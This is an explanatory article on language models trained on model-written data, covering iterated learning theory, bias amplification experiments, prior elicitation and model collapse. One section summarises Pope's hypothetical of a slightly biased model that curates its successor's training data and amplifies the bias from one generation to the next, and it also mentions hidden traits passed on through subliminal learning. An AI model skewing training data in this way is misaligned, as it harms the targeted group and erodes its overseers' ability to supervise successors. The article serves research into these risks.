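# Self-generated training data and the inheritance of model priors

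## How language models come to learn from their own output

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network that training adjusts. People wrote nearly all the text used to train the first large models. Developers now also train a model on answers it has just produced, data sets its predecessors generated, and web pages people made with chatbots.

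Text written by a model carries traces of that model, such as phrases it often uses, its typical mistakes and the way it handles awkward questions. A model trained on this text can pick up these traits, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers have not yet established the extent of this effect or whether a developer would notice it.

### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first stage, starts with a network with random weights and trains it on an enormous body of text. At each position in the text, training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Model-written text enters the pretraining data through crawled web pages,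 and some developers also add synthetic documents deliberately.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on a far smaller set of example prompts and responses. Human annotators can write the responses, but it is cheaper to have a model write many and keep the good ones.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. In the older method, a second network called the reward model learns to predict these labels, and its scores are then used to train the main model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A model usually writes both responses, and a model may also choose the better one. For one of its reward models, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the order of the responses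 shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs in which the two responses' average scores clearly differed.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model samples responses, or rollouts, a grader scores them, and the update makes the high scorers more likely. The grader may be a reward model or a program that checks a sum. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with one another. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

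A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 4 of 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update therefore makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Apart from the questions, all the text the model trains on at this stage is text it generated.

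Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's finished text, which is SFT on model-written text, or from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which hold much more information per token. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can do any of this fine-tuning while training far fewer parameters. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. With a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA works the same way on human-written and model-written examples.

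### Prior, inductive bias and disposition

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. In a toy case from McCoy, Frank and Linzen's *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), a learner hears a blue triangle called a "blick", which could mean either "triangle" or "blue thing". Which meaning the learner chooses depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another when the data fit both.

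Their main experiment creates the same ambiguity in grammar. They trained small networks to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In every training question, the auxiliary that moved was both the first in the sentence and the one belonging to the main verb, so "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main verb's auxiliary" fitted equally well. They then tested the networks on sentences like "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives the correct "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first auxiliary gives a question that starts with "Don't".

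Two standard network designs, the GRU and the LSTM, behaved very differently with the same type of attention (the mechanism for looking back at the input). The typical GRU put the main auxiliary first in 78% of the test sentences, and the typical LSTM did so in 5%. The LSTM also fit familiar sentence types better, getting 98% of them exactly right compared with the GRU's 77%. Part of the difference in auxiliary choice arose because a GRU squashes its internal values into a fixed range, which has no obvious link to grammar. Removing the squashing lowered the GRU's 78% to 54%, and adding it to an LSTM raised the 5% to 43%. Copies of a third design that differed only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, put the main auxiliary first in anywhere from 17% to 90% of the test sentences. Learning rate, a setting of the optimiser, also seemed to affect which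 rule a network learned.

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, used the same kind of test to find out what earlier training adds. T5, a model pretrained on English text, and a small Transformer trained from scratch both learned the task, getting 100% and 95% of familiar sentence types exactly right. On sentences where the rules give different answers, T5 chose the main auxiliary 87% of the time and the small Transformer 7%. T5 is much larger, which could also explain the gap. But the researchers also tested pretrained models' architectures with randomised weights, and these relied on word order like the other networks without pretraining, so the difference came from the learned weights.

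A prior is what a learner expects or tends to do before it sees new data. For a language model, it consists of the tendencies already in the model's weights when a training stage begins. The prior is one source of inductive bias, alongside architecture and optimiser. A student model trained on another model's text can acquire that model's learned tendencies, but not its architecture or optimiser.

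The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means an explicit probability distribution over hypotheses, but it is used more loosely for language models. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, trained a network to learn formal language patterns from few examples, as a Bayesian model does. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, reply that the procedure installs no prior in the standard sense. They argue that it gives the weights a favourable starting point without changing the training objective, and that the network overfits where a Bayesian learner would not. This objection is fair, and it also applies to language models, whose "priors" are favourable or unfavourable starting points that are not guaranteed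 to combine with new data according to Bayes' rule.

How much of a prior survives the next stage of training also varies. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes this in diagonal linear networks, a toy model simple enough for exact algebra. Depending on the scale of the initial weights, fine-tuning either relies on what the network learned in pretraining or ignores it. The more it relies on pretraining, the less it learns new features, though a middle regime allows some of both. Large language models are very different from diagonal linear networks, so the theory is better evidence that persistence can vary than a forecast of how much to expect.

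A disposition, or trait, is a stable tendency in behaviour, such as flattery or a willingness to deceive. DeepSeek documents a harmless one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it trained by RL alone, tended to reason as "we" or to avoid the first person. Its successor DeepSeek-R1 wrote "I" more often, because the company had fine-tuned it on reasoning in the first person, which users find more engaging. (DeepSeek adds that the style may win trust it hasn't earned.)

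A model can also acquire a trait that isn't visible in its training data. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a matching test in which the task is to pick, from eight candidate behaviours, the one that a given fine-tuning data set induced. According to the instructions, a data set can look like ordinary, benign instruction-following and still reliably induce one of these behaviours. In the most extreme case, subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data whose content is unrelated to that trait.

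### Four routes from output to training data

Language models learn from their own output most directly in reinforcement learning (RL), where the same weights generate the text and receive the update. The model's initial tendencies carry over through both the weights and the data, and each persists until an update changes it. R1-Zero is one of the purest published examples. DeepSeek applied RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning, running 10,400 training steps with 32 questions per step and 16 sampled answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

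A developer can also discard the weights and keep the text. DeepSeek did so twice on the way to R1:

1. It sampled reasoning from R1-Zero and kept answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the reasoning in a more conversational style.
2. It fine-tuned the base model on these "cold-start" examples, thousands of them, and ran RL on the result.
3. It sampled from that RL model, kept only correct answers, and so collected about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others, partly from the data that had trained DeepSeek-V3, including material on "self-cognition".
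4. It fine-tuned on all 800,000 and finished with another round of RL.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the last fine-tuning started afresh from DeepSeek-V3-Base instead of continuing from the RL model, so only data passed from the RL model to the new one. The two models still share a base model, so they are more closely related than a transfer of data alone might suggest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among those that followed the same recipe.

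A third route is distillation into a successor or a smaller model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, which beat the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. In the simplest form, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) explains that a deployed student builds on its own earlier words, so a single wrong token can put it in a situation the teacher's text never covered. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token, so the student learns the teacher's preferences on text the student wrote.

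Several 2026 recipes use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models into one. In *Motif 3* (2026), the student wrote 512 responses per batch, and each went to one of seven specialist teachers according to its subject. The automatic graders were switched off, so the teachers' probabilities were the only training signal. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar use of specialists in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. It also describes Nemotron-Cascade 2, which used earlier checkpoints from its own training as teachers, including the initial SFT model, to restore abilities that RL had thrown out of balance.

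Distillation normally trains a student without copying the teacher's weights, but the distinction isn't always clear. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that when several specialist teachers share a base model, a developer can calculate the merged model's weights directly, layer by layer, after running each teacher on a few hundred of its own answers.

In the fourth route, model-written text enters the training data without anyone deciding to include it, because people publish it online and crawlers collect it. DeepSeek reports that it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added, but found that some of the pages contained large numbers of answers from OpenAI's models. Again, only data carries over, this time from unknown models that may be unrelated to the one being trained.

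All four routes are therefore in regular use, and DeepSeek's paper alone documents all of them. The proportions are harder to establish. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety and capabilities, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" in the training mix beside public web text and other data sets, but doesn't specify the amount or the models used. The detailed recipes come from the developers most willing to publish them, and practice elsewhere could differ.

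### How much of the web is model-written

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study from August 2026, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran an AI-text detector over 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. But most of the web is old, and among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35%, which is the best current figure for new pages.

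One weakness of the 35% estimate is that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that those pages are not a random subset. However, a separate study by Dolezal and colleagues supports the estimate, having also found 35% for newly published websites using the Internet Archive.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a higher estimate than Pew's for the web as a whole. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Both studies used Common Crawl and the same detector. Including other languages can't explain the higher estimate, since they found more AI text on English pages than on others. Differences in method may explain it, since they left out very short pages, weighted the sample to match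 the crawl, and corrected for both false positives and false negatives, whereas Pew reported the share its detector flagged. The trend is less open to dispute. They estimate that the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 a year since.

Developers filter what they crawl, so none of these numbers measures the share of model-written text in a training set. Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from the least connected sites, such as small businesses and personal pages, while the figure for the most central sites was 11.6%. A developer who favours well-linked sources will therefore take in less model-written text. Even so, chatbots' writing habits are spreading through the material. Bestvater and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2026 em dashes became about twice as frequent on newly published pages, and the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction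 nearly three times as frequent. The best-known worry about training on model output is model collapse, the loss of rare cases and variety over repeated rounds.

### Why data may be the riskier channel

In *Research agenda: Supervising AIs improving AIs* (2023), Quintin Pope summarised work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler. He expected AI systems to take a growing part in training their successors, with each generation shaping the next. They might improve the algorithm (architecture, optimiser, loss function) or the data, and Pope tentatively judged improving the data to be more dangerous.

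One reason is that data affects behaviour more directly than architecture does. On this view, architectural changes are mostly "value neutral". An LSTM may be worse than a Transformer at learning from context, but there is little reason to expect it to be more hostile to users. The grammar experiments complicate this view somewhat, because changing only the architecture reversed what the network learned. But those experiments concerned word order, and a bias towards one syntactic rule is weak evidence of a bias towards bad values. Pope's claim remains a plausible conjecture.

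Pope also argued that AI was closer to automating work on data than work on algorithms. In 2023, models could already do many simple curation tasks at human level but were far from human level at AI research. They have since come closer at research, but data work is still nearer to being automated. In DeepSeek's pipeline, a model routinely rewrote, translated and graded training examples, while Anthropic still judged in its September 2026 system card that its model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists.

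The remaining reason is that Pope expected a new algorithm would be unlikely to break safety methods. For example, if another operator replaced a Transformer's attention, training on human feedback should still work after some tedious tuning. Pope wanted experiments to check this.

Pope's main example of how training data could go wrong is a model with a slight bias against some group of people. Its developers ask it to clean the next model's training set by deleting "factually implausible" texts. It deletes a few too many favourable texts about the group and keeps a few too many hostile ones. The next model comes out more biased, and it does the next round of cleaning. Any mild preference could grow in this way, including one for a particular style of writing. Word meanings might also drift, which would be a problem for supervision because people supervise a model by reading its words. Pope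 described this mechanism but did not measure it. A slight bias could also fade if each round brings in enough fresh human text or uses a grader that penalises the bias.

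## Why a chain of learners drifts towards its prior

When each model trains on the previous model's output, a slight bias can grow or fade. Which of these happens is partly a mathematical question, and researchers studying the evolution of human language studied it first. People learn their language from speakers who learned it the same way, and in 2001 Simon Kirby turned this into a simple model called iterated learning. The first learner sees some data, infers a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce new data. The second learner sees only the new data, infers its own hypothesis, and produces data for the third. In Kirby's model, a hypothesis is a language and the data are utterances. For a chatbot, the hypothesis could be a rate of flattery and the data a batch of responses.

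Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* that if every learner follows Bayes' rule and chooses its hypothesis by sampling, such a chain converges to the prior the learners share, regardless of the data that started it.

### The chain as a Gibbs sampler

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis h. After seeing data d it has a posterior,

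P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

Here P(d | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if h is true. P(d) is the average likelihood over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. A sampling learner draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners have the same prior and know how each hypothesis generates data.

The proof starts by showing that a chain that has reached the prior stays there:

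1. Suppose a learner holds each hypothesis h with probability P(h).
2. It produces data d with probability P(d | h). Averaging over the hypotheses it might hold gives Σ P(d | h) P(h), which is P(d).
3. The next learner sees d and picks hypothesis h′ with probability P(h′ | d). Averaging over the data gives Σ P(h′ | d) P(d), and by Bayes' rule this equals Σ P(d | h′) P(h′).
4. The probabilities P(d | h′) add up to 1 over all possible data sets, so the sum is P(h′), and the next learner's hypotheses also follow the prior.

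A chain that starts away from the prior still converges to it, because iterated learning is a form of Gibbs sampling. Statisticians use a Gibbs sampler when they can't sample directly from a joint distribution of two quantities. It redraws each quantity in turn, given the current value of the other. Iterated learning does this for the joint distribution P(d | h) P(h), since inference redraws the hypothesis given the data and production redraws the data given the hypothesis. The convergence theorems for Gibbs samplers therefore apply, and the distance to the prior shrinks geometrically.

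Intuitively, a chain of learners drifts towards its prior because the original data enter the chain only once, while the prior enters at every step. The drift requires that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. If two languages disagree about everything and speakers never make mistakes, for example, each language is passed down unchanged forever.

### A worked example

Take batches of ten responses, each of which either flatters the user or doesn't. Let the prior over the rate of flattery be Beta(2, 8), a distribution equivalent to having already seen two flattering responses and eight plain ones. Its mean is 2/10, or 0.2. A learner that sees k flattering responses out of ten has the posterior Beta(2 + k, 18 − k), with mean (2 + k)/20. If its teacher flatters at rate r, then k averages 10r, and the learner's expected rate is

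(2 + 10r) / 20 = 0.1 + 0.5r.

Suppose the original source flatters 80% of the time. The first learner's expected rate is 0.5, the second's 0.35, the third's 0.275 and the fourth's about 0.24. The expected rate stops changing only when r = 0.1 + 0.5r, which gives r = 0.2, and each round halves the remaining distance to that value. Individual learners still vary around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.12 once the chain has settled into the prior.

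Larger batches slow the drift without changing where it ends. With N responses per round, a fraction N/(N + 10) of the distance to the prior remains after each round, so halving the distance takes about 7 rounds at N = 100 and about 70 at N = 1,000.

Fresh data does change where the drift ends. Let two of the ten responses in each round come from the original source and eight from the previous learner, with nothing to mark which is which. Now k averages 8r + 1.6, and the expected rate is

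(2 + 8r + 1.6) / 20 = 0.18 + 0.4r.

The rate settles at 0.18/0.6 = 0.30. A learner that saw only the two fresh responses would estimate the same rate, (2 + 1.6)/(10 + 2) = 0.30, so the eight recycled responses have no effect in the long run. The long-run rate depends on the number of fresh examples per round relative to the strength of the prior, which here is worth ten examples, and not on the percentage of fresh data. If the batch grows to 100 with the same 20% fresh, it contains 20 fresh responses and the chain settles at (2 + 16)/(10 + 20) = 0.6.

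### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

Sampling from the posterior is a slightly odd way to learn, because a learner who wants to be right should pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice. This small change can make the chain exaggerate the prior rather than reproduce it.

Griffiths and Kalish's example has two languages, each with a single word that speakers use for some objects and not for others. The learner sees one object and whether the speaker says the word. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and the prior gives the first language a probability of 0.6. A chain of samplers ends up speaking the first language 60% of the time. For MAP learners, the paper's formula gives 95%. When the languages agree on an object, the learner gets no evidence about which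 one it is hearing, so a sampler picks the first language 60% of the time while a MAP learner always does. The figure for MAP learners is 95% for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95, so their chain preserves which language the prior favours but not how strongly.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths used the same idea in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* to explain why human languages are so regular. In their model, a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, which gives 256 possible languages. A fully regular language puts all four meanings in one class. They chose a weak prior, under which a fully regular language is only 1.7 times as probable as one that uses four different classes. The four fully regular languages together have 2.3% of the prior probability. In a chain of MAP learners, their share rises to 58% when each learner sees ten examples and to 84% when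 each sees three. For MAP learners, the number of examples therefore affects the final distribution as well as how quickly the chain reaches it.

The end of a chain therefore doesn't show how strong a bias was, since a nearly universal habit may have begun as a faint preference. It also doesn't show that anything rewarded the habit, because cultural transmission can produce apparent adaptations without natural selection, according to the 2007 journal article *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*.

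### Sampling loss is a separate effect

A chain can also change without a prior. Suppose the first learner fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to 100 numbers by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior and picks the curve that best fits the sample. Each later learner does the same with 100 new numbers drawn from the previous learner's curve. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample mean is slightly closer to the sample than the true mean is, so on average the estimate is 99/100 of the true variance. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37% of the original. The median is only about 13%, because a few chains with unusually high variance raise the average.

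The curve's centre also moves, by roughly 0.8 of the original standard deviation over the 100 rounds, but it's as likely to go left as right. A prior makes chains that start in different places converge, whereas with sampling loss alone, each chain narrows around wherever it has drifted by chance. The flattery example also drifts at random if the learner has no prior and copies the observed rate. The expected rate then stays at 0.8, but individual chains get stuck, 80% of them at always flattering and 20% at never flattering.

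Real training probably mixes the two. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) argues that what others describe as drift in models trained on AI-generated data is a gradual shaping of the text to suit the models' preferences. In its experiments, people and Llama 3 70B developed artificial vocabularies in a guessing game, and the vocabularies that suited the model varied less than those that suited people. That fits a pull towards a prior, but the evidence is indirect because the model only read examples in its prompt and was not retrained.

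### An extension to language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) added a filter to the chain, because developers rarely train on everything a model writes. Between learning and producing data, each learner goes through an "interaction phase", which rules out hypotheses that fail at some task. The filter could stand for a correctness check, a human rater or another model's ranking. Their main proposition is that after enough generations the learners put all their probability on a single hypothesis, a peak of the prior among those that pass the filter.

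For one generation with m examples, the new hypothesis is approximately the one that maximises

E[log P(d | h)] + (1/m) log P(h),

where the average E runs over data from the previous hypothesis. The first term is highest for the previous hypothesis itself, since nothing predicts its output better. The second pulls towards the prior, and its weight shrinks as m grows. A hypothesis with a higher prior can therefore take over only if it predicts the old one's output almost as well. With big batches and clearly distinct hypotheses, a chain could sit for a very long time somewhere other than the prior's highest point. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the slowdown, and they guarantee only a stationary point such as a local peak.

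The proof assumes that all generations share one prior, that they learn by Bayes' rule and pass on the most probable hypothesis, that the batches are large enough, and that the filter is a perfect yes-or-no test. The assumption that learners pass on the most probable hypothesis is hard to apply to language models, because they sample their text. Griffiths and Kalish showed that a learner that averages over its whole posterior when producing data generates the same chain of data as one that samples a hypothesis from it. That chain converges to the prior, not to the prior's peak. Ren and colleagues argue that a model reading examples in its prompt in effect settles on one hypothesis before it generates text. This is reasonable when the examples clearly favour one hypothesis, but doubtful otherwise.

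Their experiments still support amplification. In one, a model inferred which of five objects switch on a light, used its rule to write new examples, and passed them to a fresh copy of itself. All learning happened in the prompt, without changing the weights. The researchers introduced a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding the instruction "Turn off the screen after the experiment". Over the generations, rules with the screen off became more probable, especially when the evidence for the true rule was weak.

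A filter stops only the biases it tests for. With no filter, an older version of GPT-3.5 ended with rules that explained an average of 4.8 of the 8 original examples. When an external program checked each rule, the average rose to 7.7. But the check couldn't correct the planted bias, because the original examples fitted either setting of the screen. In all four models, the share of chains ending with the screen off rose or stayed the same.

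Another experiment had models invent acronyms, which they tend to make out of common words. Starting from 8 common words among 20 examples, unfiltered chains ended at 98% common words. Chains that passed on only uncommon words ended at 34%.

The experiment closest to real training used DPO to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on fresh pairs of its own responses, which another language model ranked for helpfulness. Responses grew longer during training, well beyond the length produced by ordinary preference training. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but a stronger instruction reduced helpfulness. Ren and colleagues interpret the growth as amplification of a prior. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two experiments, because the ranking model may simply favour long answers.

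### Using the chain to measure a prior

If a chain of samplers ends at the prior, running one can reveal that prior. Psychologists have done this with people for years, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, did it with GPT-4. To find GPT-4's prior over men's lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and they asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity they tested, at a temperature of 1, so that the answers were samples rather than always the most probable answer.

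They elicited several kinds of prior:

- the strength of causes, such as how often a protein switches a gene on or off;
- the bias of a coin;
- six everyday quantities: men's lifespans, film grosses, film running times, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and baking times for cakes;
- the dates of three speculative events, where GPT-4's median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

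Zhu and Griffiths tested statistically whether the answers had stopped changing. They estimated that the chains needed between 1 step (coins) and 11 steps (film grosses) to do so, and 11 leaves little margin in a chain of 12. They also compared the distributions by eye with published ones from human chains. The peaks for everyday quantities matched, except that people overestimate pharaohs' reigns and GPT-4 was more accurate. For coins, GPT-4's prior was concentrated near 0 and 1, as people's is.

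In the most demanding check, they asked GPT-4 for new causal judgments and tried to predict them with Bayesian models using different priors. For causes that produce an effect, the elicited prior's predictions correlated 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, against 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. The elicited prior is therefore a little better overall, but the test isn't strong evidence that the method found exactly the right distribution. The method also depends on GPT-4 assuming the same process that the program uses to generate the data. If GPT-4 doesn't assume, for example, that the man's age is equally likely to fall anywhere in his life, the chain can settle on something other than GPT-4's prior.

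*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) measured a different kind of prior, the probability a model gives to every possible sentence. BERT is an earlier language model that fills in hidden words instead of continuing a text. The procedure, which resembles the children's game of Telephone, hides one token of a sentence, lets BERT sample a replacement, and repeats this thousands of times.

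BERT learns to fill each gap separately, so its predictions for different gaps need not fit a single distribution over sentences. If a chain fills the gaps in a fixed order, the result can depend on that order. Choosing the gap at random each time gives one well-defined distribution. Chains could also get stuck. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", no single replacement was likely to break up the phrase, so on each pass the researchers gave the chain a 1-in-1,000 chance of restarting from a fully hidden sentence.

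"Probing BERT's Priors with Serial Reproduction Chains" checked convergence by starting chains from 20 Wikipedia sentences, half probable under BERT and half improbable, and confirmed that the chains mixed. It then compared 5,000 sampled sentences with BERT's training text. The frequency rankings of words correlated at 0.75, against 0.48 for a rival sampling method. BERT slightly overproduced nouns, underproduced verbs and prepositions, and generated sentences like "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

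### Where gradient descent departs from the theory

Both elicitation methods leave the weights fixed. They measure what a trained model expects when it reads a prompt, and the model may drift somewhere else if it is retrained on its own output. Retraining also depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training, and it is a poor match for posterior sampling because gradient descent returns one set of weights. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be read as a form of MAP estimation, which would put fine-tuning among the learners that exaggerate their priors. But Ren and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training before the model has fully learned the data. So the theory gives a likely direction of drift, but much less information about its speed or end point.

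The learners in a chain may also have different priors. Text on the web comes from many models, and each new model may have a different architecture and different training data. Ren and colleagues mixed GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 in one chain and still found amplification, but those models may have similar tendencies. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews earlier modelling work, which found that stronger biases tend to dominate when learners differ more. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* entry still treats communities with mixed biases as an open question.

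Batch size also matters, since fine-tuning sets are very large by the standards of this literature. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which fine-tunes language models on their own text for ten generations, passes on 50,000 passages per generation and expects this to slow amplification without eliminating it. Increasing the batch size from one generation to the next can do more than slow the drift. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) proved that for any discrete class of languages, lengthening the training slightly and steadily is enough to stop a chain from losing what the first teacher taught. In the flattery example, doubling the batch every round makes the expected rate settle at about 0.33 instead of 0.2, without fresh data.

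The biggest departure may be where each round starts. The theorem needs every learner to begin from the same prior. DeepSeek came close to this when it went back to its base model for the last fine-tuning of R1, but many self-training loops continue from the previous round's weights. Suppose the first learner in the flattery example, now expecting a rate of 0.5, writes ten responses and updates on them without resetting. If its current beliefs are Beta(a, b), its next expected rate is

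(a + 10a/(a + b)) / (a + b + 10) = a/(a + b),

exactly what it was before. The average stays at 0.5 however many rounds follow, and the learner only becomes more certain. An ideal Bayesian that keeps its weights, so to speak, has no tendency to drift back to 0.2 or to amplify anything. Real networks aren't ideal Bayesians and could still drift, but this is one possible reason why repeated fine-tuning has rarely amplified traits in experiments.

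## What repeated rounds of self-training do in experiments

Researchers first studied repeated self-training to find out whether a model trained on its predecessor's text would produce worse text. They later asked whether it would become more flattering, gloomier or more hostile. These questions need separate answers because a model can lose variety without gaining a trait, or gain one while still writing fluently.

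### Model collapse and the data that limit it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of model collapse, defining it as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. Early on, models lose the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare cases. Later, the models' output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less.

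In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next model on this data and repeated the process. They tracked the damage with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles.

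In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, training only on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, but the increase was minor when every generation also saw a random 10% of the original articles. Those runs also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained articles may not explain the whole difference. Later generations wrote more text that the first model considered highly probable, but also some that it would almost never have produced. For example, when given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

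The paper traces collapse to finite samples, to models too simple for the data, and to training procedures that favour some solutions over others. Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. If a phrase appears once in 20,000 sentences and a model reproduces every frequency perfectly, a sample of 10,000 of its sentences has a 61% chance of missing the phrase. A successor that learns only from a sample without the phrase will never write it. Shumailov and colleagues proved that in chains of Gaussians like the one described earlier, the variance falls to zero with probability 1, even if each round uses an unbiased estimate of it.

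They generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one at random, and this probably sped up the narrowing. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, point out that such methods would over-represent common text even if the model matched the real distribution exactly. The difference between random sampling and beam search is close to the difference between learners that sample a hypothesis and learners that exaggerate their prior by always picking the most probable one.

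The main objection to the collapse experiments is that they discard real data, whereas the human-written web remains available when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse can be avoided if real and synthetic data accumulate together. *Collapse or Thrive* (2025) tested this idea on Gaussian estimation, a more flexible kind of density estimation, and language-model fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a paper on medical simulation, replacing the real data reliably produced collapse, while keeping them could hold performance steady.

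Accumulation works because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool, so its random error shifts the estimate less. Suppose the first model estimates an average from 100 real examples with a standard deviation of 1, and each model then generates 100 more examples with the same spread around its own estimate. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds an independent error with a variance of 1/100, and after 100 rounds the estimate is typically off by a full standard deviation. If all the batches are kept, the batch from round k makes up only 1/k of the pool, so its error adds a variance of 1/(100k²). The total variance stays below π²/600, or about 0.016, however many rounds are run. After 100 rounds the typical error is 0.13, compared with 0.10 for a model trained only on the real batch, even though real examples make up only 1% of the pool.

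Accumulation also stops the pull towards the prior in the flattery example, where the source flatters 80% of the time and the first learner's expected rate is 50%. If later learners all start from the same prior but see every earlier batch, including the original one, the expected rate stays at 50% instead of falling to 20%. It doesn't return to 80%, because accumulation doesn't correct the first learner's error.

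### The dispute over definitions

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions, according to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) draw on the same critique in *Position*, and accept that the most dramatic result, in which test error grows without limit, is often an artefact of replacing all the data. They are concerned instead that models will become narrow, reproducing frequent patterns while losing minority languages and viewpoints.

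Jarvis and colleagues also describe a subtler harm that accumulation might not prevent. A model's error normally falls predictably as its training set grows, but theoretical and empirical work suggests that at large scale even 1% synthetic data can make extra data less helpful than expected. In one theoretical model they use, cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as much data if all the data are real and a hundred times as much if 10% are synthetic. They note that this result depends on the assumed quality of the synthetic data, and a developer who selects good answers could do much better. A model can avoid runaway collapse and still benefit less from extra data, so the two sides are partly arguing about different quantities.

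*Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), a King's College London press release, has the smallest proposed remedy. It suggests that one data point from the outside world might prevent collapse in all cases. That could be true of total collapse, but one data point can't preserve thousands of rare facts and constructions.

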